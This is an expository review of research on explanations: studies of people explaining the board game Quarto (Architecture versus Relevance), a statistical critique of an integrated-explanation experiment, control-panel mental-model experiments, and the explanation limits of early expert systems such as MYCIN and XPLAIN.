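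The table shows how many interview passages concerned the listener's knowledge and how many concerned the listener's interests. The counts can be compared within a row but not down a column, because the interviewers replayed a different number of scenes from each stage. The questions asked before the meeting were about board games in general.

| Stage | Knowledge of Architecture | Knowledge of Relevance | Interest in Architecture | Interest in Relevance |
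|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 46 | 35 | 58 | 107 |
| Scenes from the start | 53 | 13 | 25 | 2 |
| Scenes from the middle | 89 | 32 | 66 | 23 |
| Scenes from the end | 31 | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| After the conversation | 134 | 86 | 83 | 65 |

Before they met the listener, explainers expected much more interest in Relevance than in Architecture, but once the conversation began, they saw interest almost only in Architecture. Part of this change comes from the interview questions. The first interview asked which aspects of board games the listener would find important and enjoy. That question encourages answers about winning and good company, and eight of the nine explainers mentioned winning. For the replayed scenes, the interviewers asked about the listener's "knowledge needs". They chose this wording because it had produced fuller answers in pilot studies, but it also encourages answers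 about rules.

The explainers expected listeners to care about a game's purpose, but they began with its pieces. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the explainers assumed everyone knows what board games are for. That assumption is reasonable for Quarto, but starting with the parts may depend on the listener already knowing the purpose. The researchers say that studies are still needed on how people begin when the object is new and has a specific function.

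*Perception and Consideration of the Explainees' Needs for Satisfying Explanations*, a short companion paper by Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, reports that explainers had difficulty anticipating interest in Relevance and often learned of it only when the listener spoke up. In the replayed scenes, explainers inferred an interest in Relevance six times and heard one expressed 21 times. The proportions were similar for Architecture, with 33 inferred and 85 expressed, so explainers seem to have relied on listeners to say what they wanted to know about either side.

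The explainers also stopped before they thought the listener knew everything. They believed some listeners still had no clear picture of the game and some didn't know what to do in particular situations. They said they stopped anyway because some details didn't matter and others couldn't be explained in the abstract and had to wait until the listener played. The gaps in Architecture were mostly details that didn't matter. The gaps in Relevance were more serious because they concerned how to use what the listener had just learned. But many explainers noticed the gaps only when they watched the recording, so not all of them had decided at the time that the gaps were acceptable.

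If explainers depend on listeners to speak up, a quiet listener should get a poorer explanation. Fisher describes a test of this. In 64 ordinary conversations about Quarto, listeners raised about four new topics each, usually by asking a question, and explainers took up 83% of them. In a separate study with 41 explainers, the listeners were assistants who had learned to give only neutral signals that they were following. These explainers covered 37% of the possible topics, compared with 49% in the ordinary conversations, and their conversations lasted two and a half minutes on average rather than five and a half.

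Fisher treats the number of topics covered as a measure of an explanation's quality, which is questionable because a short explanation can be good. But the result shows that a listener's questions prompt the explainer to give information they would otherwise leave out.

### Listeners who played a part

In an ordinary conversation it is hard to tell whether the explainer is following the listener or the other way round. In 2023 Terfloth and colleagues proposed separating the two by telling some listeners that they would have to build the game and others that they were choosing a present for a friend. *Navigating the dual nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which 72 participants explained Quarto to actors who pretended not to know the game. Some of the actors showed an interest in Architecture and the others in Relevance.

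Statements about Relevance made up 28% of what the explainers said when the actors showed an interest in Architecture, and 40% when they showed an interest in Relevance. The explainers adapted to the listener, but even someone who wanted to know why things mattered heard mostly about parts and rules. Some of the increase may simply have come from explainers answering questions, because a listener who asks about strategy will usually get an answer about strategy.

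The lower figure is close to the 31% that the 2023 study found with ordinary listeners. The comparison is rough because the earlier count includes what listeners said, but it suggests that a listener's interest in Architecture changed the explanations little, since explainers already talked about it a lot. The explainers' beliefs about the listeners support this. They noticed when an actor was interested in Relevance, but they thought both groups of actors were equally interested in Architecture. Terfloth and colleagues conclude that explainers take an interest in Architecture for granted. According to TRR 318, explainers adapted to the listener "provided that this was consistent with their own explanatory plan". Explainers in the 2023 interviews described their openings in the same way.

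The researchers expected people to make more iconic gestures, which depict a shape or a movement, when the listener was interested in Architecture. People made fewer, at 8.7% compared with 13.7% when the listener was interested in Relevance. Explaining Relevance also gives people plenty to show with their hands, such as a piece completing a line, though it can seem more abstract and harder to picture than Architecture.

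*Do Explainers Perceive the Explainees' Specific Interests and Knowledge?*, a related experiment with 65 participants, used actors in the same way but replaced the interviews with questionnaires. Explainers watched their conversation again and rated the listener's interests and knowledge at six points. The interest ratings differed significantly depending on which side of the game the actor had asked about, so people can detect what interests a listener when the listener makes it plain. The knowledge ratings differed too, although the actors had set out to signal only an interest. This could be a sensible inference, since an explainer who has just answered several questions about strategy has reason to think the listener now knows something about it.

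### How much does the missing game matter?

A glance at the board would have answered many of the questions that listeners asked about Architecture. Schaffer and colleagues quote one listener who asked what the game looks like and another who asked whether exactly one piece is big, blue and round. With the game on the table, an explainer could have replaced several sentences by holding up two pieces and saying "these two match".

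Terfloth and colleagues concede that the missing game may have influenced the beginnings of the explanations "quite drastically", and some explainers told the researchers that its absence surprised them. The researchers still think it made little difference to how natural the conversations were. They may be right, as people do describe games they don't have with them. But even if the conversations were natural, the missing game may have affected the finding that people talk mostly about Architecture, because the researchers chose the empty table partly because they expected it to make people say more about the pieces.

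The empty table may also have reduced the talk about Relevance. Fisher reports a study of 20 pairs of English speakers in which one partner described unfamiliar tools, musical instruments, foods and animals to the other. Listeners asked roughly three questions each about what the objects were for or how they worked when the objects were in front of them, and roughly one when they weren't. Other kinds of question showed no significant difference. The objects were not games, and the listeners were preparing for a memory test on names, so the result may not carry over to Quarto. If it does, an empty table distorts the balance by both adding description and reducing questions about use.

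The explainers' lack of experience may have had a similar effect. Knowing the rules is enough to describe the board and the pieces, but a person who has played five rounds may have little advice about strategy. One explainer said that a turn to Relevance was about sharing experience, not knowledge, which someone who had never played could not have done. Experienced players might include far more Relevance in their explanations, or they might forget to mention it because it seems obvious to them.

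### Is starting with the parts a good method?

In *Navigating the dual nature*, Terfloth and colleagues leave open why Architecture dominates explanations regardless of what the listener wants. The reason may be people's intuitions about teaching, or that nobody can understand a technical artifact without first learning its structure. Quarto gives some support to the second possibility, since a warning about the last tall piece means nothing to a listener who doesn't know that height counts.

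That is a reason to put some Architecture first, but not to give it 60% to 72% of the explanation. The figures may be that high partly because rules take longer to state. An explainer needs several sentences to cover four traits, the board, the turns and the ways to win, but only one to say that you should count the safe pieces before you complete a three. A share of statements measures how much people said about each side, which is a poor guide to how much each side matters.

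People may also start with a list of parts because it is convenient for them. A list is easy to recite in order and requires no knowledge of the listener. The explainers whom Schaffer and colleagues interviewed said repeatedly that they couldn't always attend to the listener's needs because they were concentrating on giving the explanation. Schaffer and colleagues point out that a computer would not be under the same strain. This weakens the case for having it copy the human pattern.

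The evidence for this pattern is narrow. Most of the participants were students at German universities, the studies came from one research centre, and the counts of Architecture and Relevance are for a single game. Listeners can't play that game at all without knowing its parts, but they could learn to use a phone without that knowledge. The German research funder DFG's project description, *Co-constructing duality-enhanced explanations (A04)*, lists human explanations of digital artifacts as future work.

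None of the Quarto studies described here compared what listeners learned from different explanations. Terfloth and colleagues had the pairs play the game and take tests afterwards, but in their 2023 paper they analysed only the conversations and interviews. People might explain games this way because it works, or because it is how others explained games to them. To find out, researchers have to vary the explanation themselves and test the listeners.

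## Does the mix or the order of an explanation change what the listener learns?

For *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth and colleagues trained five student assistants to explain Quarto in three ways, to compare what listeners learned from each. Architecture-focused explanations dealt mostly with the pieces, the board and the rules, and relevance-focused ones with strategy, aims and likely mistakes. In integrated explanations, the assistants gave the two sides about equal time and were told to connect them explicitly.

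The assistants were trained for half an hour. They learned the theory, looked at transcripts of earlier conversations and practised sorting remarks into the two categories. They worked without a script, and each explained the game in all three ways, so that one assistant's skill at explaining would not favour one condition. The listeners were students who didn't know Quarto and thought the explainer was another volunteer. They found the conversations about equally natural in all three conditions. As in the earlier studies, the board and pieces were not on the table.

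The table shows that the explainers followed their instructions. Its last two rows are the shares multiplied by the average conversation length, and are only a rough guide because the listeners talked too.

| | Architecture-focused | Relevance-focused | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners in the analysis | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| Explainer's talk on Architecture | 71.7% | 26.0% | 44.4% |
| Explainer's talk on Relevance | 5.9% | 57.1% | 38.7% |
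| Average length | 4.4 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| Rough time on Architecture | 3.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Rough time on Relevance | 0.3 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

Afterwards the 104 listeners took the test of comprehension (knowing facts about the game) and enabledness (deciding what to do in a pictured position). Terfloth and colleagues predicted that Architecture would help comprehension more, that Relevance would help enabledness more, and that integrated explanations would do best on both.

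The focused explanations had no such effects. Listeners who heard mostly about rules and listeners who heard mostly about strategy scored similarly on both parts of the test. The researchers found no significant difference in comprehension between any of the groups (p = .500). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations worked equally well, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

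The integrated group scored highest on enabledness. Terfloth and colleagues compared it with the two focused groups combined and found that it scored significantly higher (p = .030). The averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.46), which would be a useful gain from explaining something differently for a few minutes.

The researchers give a plausible account of why the gain appeared only there. A listener may be able to judge a statement about the game after hearing about either what the rules allow or what is at stake. But choosing a move in a particular position requires knowing both, and only the integrated explainers had tried to connect them.

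### How firm is the advantage of integrated explanations?

The significant result depends on combining the two focused groups. When Terfloth and colleagues compared all three groups at once, the differences in enabledness were not significant (p = .087). In pairwise comparisons, the integrated group's lead over the Relevance-focused group was significant before correcting for multiple comparisons (p = .020) but not after (p = .064). Its lead over the Architecture-focused group was not significant even without the correction (p = .156).

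Combining the groups is defensible because the theory predicts that integration beats a narrow focus, and a larger comparison group makes a real difference easier to detect. But the prediction was that integrated explanations would beat each kind of focused explanation, and the combined test can succeed when they clearly beat only one. The researchers also cited the focused groups' similar scores as a reason to combine them, so the choice rested partly on the data. In addition, the p-value of .030 is not adjusted for a second test, on comprehension. A common adjustment for two tests lowers the threshold to .025, which this result would not meet.

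The comparison with Architecture-focused explanations is weak, but it matters most in practice. People who explain Quarto already talk mainly about its parts and rules, so anyone who wants to improve their explanations needs to know whether adding Relevance helps. The experiment gives better evidence that adding Architecture helps an explanation full of strategy, but few people would give such an explanation.

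Terfloth and colleagues excluded two listeners who failed a question designed to catch people who weren't reading carefully. Including them raises the p-value for the combined comparison to .111. Excluding them was reasonable, because their answers seemed to follow a fixed pattern, and the researchers report the analysis both ways. Still, the finding is fragile, because it disappears when two people out of 106 are added back.

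The test of enabledness was also imprecise. Its reliability, a measure of how far the answers to the six items rise and fall together, was .49, and researchers usually hope for at least .70. Random error in a test blurs real differences on average, and Terfloth and colleagues argue that the true effect is therefore probably larger than the one they found. But random error also makes results vary from one sample to the next, and a small study is most likely to reach significance when that variation happens to favour the hypothesis, so the significant result may overstate the effect. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from about 0.04 to 0.88 standard deviations, which is from almost no effect to a large one.

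Explanation length also complicates the comparison, since the Architecture-focused conversations were much shorter than the others. The researchers reply that the Relevance-focused conversations were at least as long as the integrated ones and brought no such benefit. This is a good argument that time alone did not make the difference, but the amount said about each topic might have. By the rough figures in the table, the integrated group heard as much about Architecture as the Architecture-focused group, plus nearly three minutes about Relevance. The Relevance-focused group heard roughly a third less about Architecture than either. Perhaps the integrated group did better simply because it heard a decent amount about both, whether or not anyone connected them.

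A fourth group that heard the same facts about both sides in two separate, unconnected blocks could have settled this. The recordings can't settle it, because the coders counted remarks about Architecture and about Relevance but not the connections between them. They labelled only 0.2% of what the integrated explainers said as "both", the same share as for the Architecture-focused explainers, though a connection can stretch over several remarks. The researchers checked whether listeners learned more when the conversation switched often between the two sides, and found no sign that they did. They conclude that a meaningful connection matters more than frequent switching, which may be right, but they didn't measure how meaningful the connections were.

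### Did the two focused explanations really work equally well?

Terfloth and colleagues describe the two focused conditions as completely equivalent, but their data can't show this. A test that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. To demonstrate equivalence, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out a difference that large.

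With 36 listeners in one group and 35 in the other, the experiment couldn't have ruled out much. Even if both groups had the same average score, the data would still be compatible with a true difference of almost half a standard deviation in either direction. That is about as large as the advantage the researchers report for integrated explanations, so anyone who thinks that advantage matters can't treat an undetected difference of the same size as zero.

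The way the researchers scored comprehension may also have hidden a difference. They added all 25 statements into one score because the statements about Architecture and those about Relevance had not separated statistically in two earlier samples, of 157 and 134 people. If the Architecture-focused listeners knew more about the rules and the Relevance-focused listeners knew more about strategy, the two advantages would have cancelled out in the total. Some statements were also so easy that nearly everyone got them right, which left little room for one explanation to do better than another.

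A combined score for questions about function and mechanism can hide a lot, as *Strong but wrong* (McCarthy, Courtney and Keil, 2024) shows by scoring them separately. In the experiment, 80 adults read a short illustrated lesson about something unfamiliar, such as a laser welder or a fish's swim bladder. Some read only what it was for, and others only how it worked. All then answered three multiple-choice questions about its function and three about its mechanism.

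| Lesson | Function questions right, of 3 | Mechanism questions right, of 3 | Total, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 2.75 | 1.97 | 4.72 |
| Mechanism only | 2.13 | 2.34 | 4.47 |

Each lesson gave its readers a significant advantage on the matching questions. Most of the difference disappears in the totals in the last column, which McCarthy and colleagues did not use. A researcher who looked only at those totals might conclude that what people had read made no difference.

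The scores also suggest why a lopsided explanation can do less harm than expected. Guessing would produce 0.75 correct answers out of three, and people did much better than that on the side their lesson had left out. McCarthy and colleagues infer that people can work out something about the mechanism from the function and vice versa, though they acknowledge the pictures may have helped. Quarto listeners could have done the same. Someone who hears that you must never hand over a piece with the trait shared by a row of three can guess a good deal about the rules. Architecture also still took up a quarter of the time in the Relevance-focused explanations.

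Other research has found that the focus does matter. *Crowd-counting technology within the Smart City context* reports that people understood a technology for counting crowds better after a functional explanation than after a mechanistic one, both in their own opinion and on an objective measure. This may seem to contradict the Quarto result only because the two studies asked questions of different difficulty. McCarthy and colleagues found that people learn functions more easily than mechanisms, so a comparison can favour functional explanations just because the questions that go with them are easier. Knowing what a technology is for is also only a small part of what the Quarto researchers call Relevance.

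### Does it help to know how a control panel works?

Kieras and Bovair (1983) observe in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* that people have two strong and opposite intuitions about the value of knowing how a device works. One is that this knowledge must help a great deal. The other is that it makes no difference, since almost everyone can use a telephone and hardly anyone knows how the telephone system works. Kieras and Bovair, psychologists at the University of Arizona, tested these intuitions in research for the US Navy, which they also published as a journal article in 1984.

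They built a control panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four lights. Forty people learned the same ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, two for when the panel worked normally and eight for when something inside it had failed. Half of them learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a description, in which the panel controlled a weapon called a phaser on the starship from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to two storage units, called accumulators, and the selector determined which accumulator could supply the phaser. This group had to answer every question in a quiz about the system correctly before learning the procedures.

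| | Studied how it works | Learned by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Average errors per procedure during teaching | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct responses over three later tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, when one was possible | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

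People took 1,141 seconds on average to learn how the panel worked, and then spent about 760 fewer seconds than the rote learners on the ten procedures. Their training still took over six minutes longer in total, so the lesson was worth the extra time only if they went on to use the panel or had to deal with something new.

Three procedures accounted for most of the time saved. They were the first one people learned and the first two in which one accumulator had failed and the operator had to switch to the other. Switching gave rote learners a longer string of arbitrary steps to learn, but it was the obvious thing to do for anyone who knew that the panel had two accumulators.

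People who had studied how the system worked were more likely than the rote learners to declare it broken without pressing a firing button. This mistake made up 28% of their errors, compared with 5% of the rote learners' errors. Both groups also did badly when the phaser had failed. A lit indicator showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the other one, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. The explanation contained everything needed to work this out, but most of the people who had studied it didn't use it.

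In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves. The five who had studied the system took 7.4 actions on average to find a procedure that needs at least seven. Four of the five who hadn't studied it started with a simpler five-action procedure and took 26 actions on average to find it. In the first round of malfunctions, those who had studied the system averaged 9.2 actions, and those who hadn't averaged 23.1. But trial and error works well when a device is simple and mistakes do no harm, and the people who hadn't studied the system caught up quickly. By their third round, they needed no more actions than the others had needed in their second.

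Kieras then asked which part of the description had helped. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984), 30 people again had to work out how to operate the panel. Some learned which control governed which power path and others did not, and some people in each group got the *Star Trek* story.

People who knew about the controls and paths needed 6.3 actions on average, with or without the story. The rest needed 21.0. Five of them had read a long account of the phaser's imaginary physics, including antimatter, dilithium crystals and collapsing energy rings, but nothing about the controls. They averaged 17.7 actions, compared with 24.3 for the five who had learned nothing about how the device worked. The difference was not significant, but with five people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

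Kieras and Bovair showed that some knowledge of Architecture, here the inside of a device, helps people who already know what they want to do. The useful part let them work out what to press. A deeper explanation, such as the physics of the phaser, was of little use for operating the panel. Because everyone already knew the goal, the experiments did not compare explaining how something works with explaining why it matters, so they don't show which of the two is more useful.

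An explainer who tells people which button controls which path has chosen those facts because they bear on what people will do, which is close to what Terfloth and colleagues mean by integration. Payne, Howes and Hill (1992) similarly recommended, in *Conceptual instructions derived from an analysis of device models*, that instructions connect a device's objects to its user's goals. The control-panel results therefore support the idea behind the Quarto experiment more firmly than that experiment's own results do, although they come from a different kind of comparison.

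### When more explanation doesn't help

A later study of a similar panel had the opposite result. Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, simulated the device on a computer and gave people one of five displays. One showed only the panel. The other four added a diagram of how the system worked, indicators of the next steps, an interactive version of the diagram, or the interactive diagram with the indicators. People who saw only the panel were the fastest and made the fewest errors, although Staderman had expected the panel with just the indicators added to do best on both measures.

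This conflict is real because Staderman followed up Kieras and Bovair's research with the same kind of task. One likely reason is that the panel is simple enough to master by trying things out, as Kieras and Bovair's rote learners did. Another is that reading a diagram on the screen takes time, and Staderman counted the time people spent on the task, whereas Kieras and Bovair measured performance after their participants had finished studying. If that explains the difference, a model of the device helps people once they have learned it but distracts them while they are still looking at it.

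One kind of explanation can also reduce the benefit of another. In *Influencing behaviour via device representation*, Duff and Barnard (1990) taught people to control a simple laboratory application. Their results supported their prediction that knowledge of the device would help less if learners also received extra instructions about procedure. A learner with a list of steps has less reason to think about why the steps work. Adding more of every kind of information may therefore not improve an explanation.

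The way an explainer presents the same information can determine what people find easy. The four experiments in *Internalization and the use specificity of device knowledge* (1993) used a device derived from Kieras and Bovair's. People received different instructions that conveyed equivalent information, then carried out different tasks. Which instructions made people faster depended on the task.

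This pattern remained after people had memorised the instructions and put them away, and after they had used the device for a considerable time. It disappeared only when they had practised enough with the particular kinds of question. When the researchers then introduced new problems, a similar pattern appeared, so the original instructions were still affecting what people could do easily.

The two sets contained the same information, so a perfect reasoner would have been equally quick with either. Real people reached some conclusions easily and had to work for the rest. An explainer therefore can't choose the best explanation of a device without knowing what the listener will do with it. The same may be true of Quarto. The positions that Terfloth and colleagues pictured tested tactics, and a listener who had to set up the board or settle a dispute about the rules might have done better with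 the Architecture-focused explanation.

### Purpose first or parts first?

In *A Right Way to Explain?*, McCarthy and Keil (2022) asked 160 adults whether a teacher should begin with what a thing is for or with how it works. They strongly preferred to begin with function, both for machines and for parts of animals and plants. Another 320 adults each read one explanation and rated the order of its contents from 1 to 100. Their ratings were about 18 points higher when function came first, according to the researchers' statistical model. A journal article with the same title followed in 2023.

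People may prefer to hear about function first because that takes them from the whole to the parts. Explaining what an engine is for means talking about the car, while explaining how it works means talking about pistons and spark plugs. In further experiments, people wanted to hear about a whole before its parts, and about a part before the parts of that part, even when the question mentioned neither function nor mechanism. McCarthy and Keil then tested the two preferences against each other. People had no clear preference between hearing first about the mechanism of a whole or the function of one of its parts, and they wanted to hear how the whole worked before learning what a part of a part was for.

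The preferred order does not seem to help people learn. In another of their 2024 experiments, McCarthy and colleagues gave 96 adults a lesson with the function first, a lesson with the mechanism first, or no lesson. People learned from the lessons. Those who read one answered an average of 2.83 of the three function questions correctly, compared with 1.06 for those who had no lesson. For mechanism questions, the averages were 2.16 and 1.09. But the order made no significant difference to either score. People who read about the mechanism first did slightly better on the mechanism questions, averaging about 2.3 compared with 2.0 (p = .061), which is the opposite of what the preference would suggest.

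Like the Quarto comparison, this experiment was too small to prove that the orders are equivalent. But McCarthy and colleagues cite earlier work of their own, also from 2024, in which teaching function first gave learners no benefit. Together the studies are good evidence against a large advantage for function-first lessons. They are consistent with the findings about preference, because people may enjoy or expect an order without learning more from it. For the same reason, listeners' approval isn't a reliable way to find out whether an explanation worked.

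Order can matter a great deal in other circumstances. McCarthy and Keil mention experiments from the 1970s in which people read passages that were so ambiguous they made little sense on their own. People understood and remembered much more when they first saw a title or picture that identified the topic. The lessons about welders and swim bladders were different because a reader could follow either half without having seen the other.

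Two older lines of research appear to favour starting with the parts. In one of them, the psychologist Richard Mayer and colleagues reported in 2002 that students who watched a narrated animation about a car's brakes were better at solving new problems about brakes if they had first learned the names of the components and how each could move. This doesn't conflict with the research on function and mechanism, since the components and the way they work together both belong to Architecture. Mayer's result concerns the order of topics within Architecture, so a teacher could follow his advice after first saying in a sentence what brakes are for.

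The other line of evidence comes from Nancy Pennington's 1987 research on how programmers understand code. As Terfloth and colleagues describe it, programmers typically work out the structure of a program, such as the order in which its instructions run, before they work out what the program does for the people who need it. Those who understood the program well kept relating each part of the code to its purpose. But these programmers were reading code without an explanation, so they had to start with the code. The order in which they learned is therefore not evidence that a teacher who knows the purpose should hold it back. The finding about relating code to purpose is more relevant to explanation, because integrated explanations are supposed to supply that connection.

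Terfloth and colleagues think that starting with Architecture gives listeners the structure they need to make sense of Relevance. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the conditions differed in both order and mix. In the first third of the conversation, Architecture made up 81% of the integrated explainers' talk that was coded as either Architecture or Relevance, compared with 31% for the Relevance-focused explainers. By the middle third, the balance was similar in both groups. The integrated group's higher enabledness could therefore come partly from hearing about Architecture first.

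Among the 33 listeners in the integrated group, the researchers found no link between the amount of Architecture at the start of an explanation and the scores at the end. The group was small enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected, and nearly all the explanations it heard probably began with enough about the pieces and rules for listeners to understand the rest.

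## What did early expert systems show about rules given without reasons?

The assistants who explained Quarto knew more than the rules, so they could add a reason whenever a listener looked puzzled. A computer program that stores only rules cannot do this. Researchers at Stanford University built such a program, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. It chained together about 450 if-then rules that the team had drawn up with medical experts, and it could print any of them in English. Users could read all of its medical reasoning, so if they still didn't understand a piece of advice, something was missing from the rules.

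### Two commands for reading the rules

One MYCIN rule applies to round organisms that test negative in the Gram stain, a laboratory test that sorts bacteria into two groups. It identifies such an organism as *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8, where 1 means definite. MYCIN applied its rules backwards, from conclusions to conditions. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity and treated each of their conditions as a new question, which it answered by applying further rules or asking the physician. It recorded every step in a tree.

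In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how a physician could explore this tree with two commands. In their sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints the rule it is using. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree and shows that MYCIN needs the category to identify the organism.

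The HOW command moves down MYCIN's tree of reasoning. When the physician asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule. When the physician asks about the Gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied the result.

WHY started as a tool for finding programming errors, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this part of the project. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, had added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version would help physicians. Randall Davis later expanded it into WHY and HOW. This origin explains some of the commands' limits, since a programmer looking for an error mainly needs to know which rule is running.

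MYCIN interpreted WHY as "How is this information useful?" Its answer described what the program would do with the information, not what the physician should make of it, even though the question sounds like one about Relevance. "Why" can stand for different questions, and MYCIN could answer only those about its own workings.

### A rule about children's teeth

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon came across a rule in the program against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. He gives the age limit there as seven, but it is eight in his two earlier texts that analyse the rule, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) and *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*,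 an edited version of a 1983 journal article.

When a young child takes tetracycline, the drug binds in the growing bones, a process Clancey calls chelation. This discolours the child's permanent teeth, an undesirable change to the body, so physicians should not give the drug. MYCIN contained only the beginning and end of this reasoning, the child's age and the ban on the drug.

The missing steps matter when a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the best drug available. As Clancey points out, tetracycline won't kill the child but the infection might, so a physician may have to accept the damage to the teeth and prescribe it. Someone who has only the rule can't reach this conclusion, because for all they know tetracycline could be fatal to children or simply not work in them. A physician who knows the reason can also see that the age limit is a rough substitute for a stage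 of growth, and wouldn't expect the danger to end at exactly that age.

A longer explanation is not necessarily more useful. Clancey notes that the chain of reasons could continue indefinitely, through the conditions for chelation and into the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because they already know why black teeth are unwelcome. A physician deciding whether to break the rule also needs to know about the teeth, since they are the harm at stake. Knowing only about chelation would help the physician little, much as the phaser's imaginary physics did little to help people operate Kieras's control panel.

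Reasons are also useful when no rule fits the case. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain) in the San Francisco Bay Area, caused by the fungus *Coccidioides*. People were normally exposed to the fungus only if they traveled to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried it to them. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed them.

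### What teaching exposed

An experienced physician might already know most of MYCIN's rules and need only a reminder. Students lacked that knowledge, as Clancey discovered when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through discussions of individual patients. Clancey reports in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that GUIDON was running by early 1979. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations for teaching, and was surprised by how little they helped students.

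For example, one rule suggests two bacteria as possible causes of bacterial meningitis when the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Only alcoholism has anything to do with the infection. The age condition comes first so that the program won't ask whether a child drinks too much. The two conditions look alike in the printed rule, so a student would naturally suppose that age is also medical evidence.

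Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. The table applies them to another rule: if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, the cause may be *E. coli* or one of two similar bacteria.

| Kind of knowledge | What it adds to the steroids rule | A question MYCIN could not answer properly |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic: the plan for tackling a problem | Look for anything that widens the range of likely causes | Why ask about alcoholism before steroids? |
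| Structural: how the facts are organised | Steroids are one of several things that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis | What do these three bacteria have in common? |
| Support: the reasons the rule holds | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection | Why should steroids point to *E. coli*? |

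MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 while the steroids rule was number 543. The numbers reflected only the order in which the team had entered the rules, so a student who copied the sequence of questions would have learned a habit with no medical basis.

These three kinds of knowledge don't correspond neatly to Architecture and Relevance. The classification of bacteria is closer to Architecture, because it describes how the subject is organised. Strategic knowledge resembles Hintikka's strategic rules, because it concerns good ways to proceed. Support knowledge justifies a rule, but it may not tell users why the rule matters to them. A program can therefore print all its rules and still leave out much of the Architecture as well as the reasons.

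Many experts had no reasons ready to write down. When the Stanford team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey concludes that they weren't consciously going through the reasoning steps that the rules left out. The link between tetracycline and teeth is the same for every child, so a physician doesn't need to work it out each time.

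Clancey didn't want to replace the rules with the theory behind them, because reasoning from a model of the disease in every ordinary case would be slow. MYCIN gave good advice without the knowledge behind its rules, but a student needs such a model to understand new facts about the disease. Clancey therefore stored the reasons alongside the rules. He wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a stage of infection. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weak.

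He also reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN, with its strategy stated separately. This took many hours with the original authors, who had to help him work out what the parts of their own rules were for.

### A program that kept its reasons

Swartout wanted to record the reasons while someone was still using them. He had worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help physicians set doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the effective dose is close to the poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it.

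When the old digitalis advisor prompted for a patient's calcium level and the physician typed "why?", it displayed a message saying that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This was accurate but didn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a cook who can make a good cake by following a recipe but can't explain what the baking powder is for.

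He solved this by having a second program, XPLAIN, write the advisor. XPLAIN started with a set of facts about the body and a set of general methods. One fact was that low potassium and high digitalis each make the heart more likely to take its rhythm from the wrong place, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. One method was to look for any condition that causes the same danger as too much of the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it.

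XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fitted this description and found low potassium and high calcium, among others. For each one, it wrote an instruction to reduce the dose and recorded the method and facts behind that instruction. When a physician asked why the new advisor needed the potassium level, the program could use this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the same risk, so it lowers the dose when potassium is low.

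Writing the reasons down also exposed a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. XPLAIN's method required the effects of such a condition to add to those of the drug, and myxedema's did not. Swartout found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but patients don't become more sensitive to it. The old advisor could print every step it took for a patient with myxedema, but the printout gave no sign that the disease was in the wrong category.

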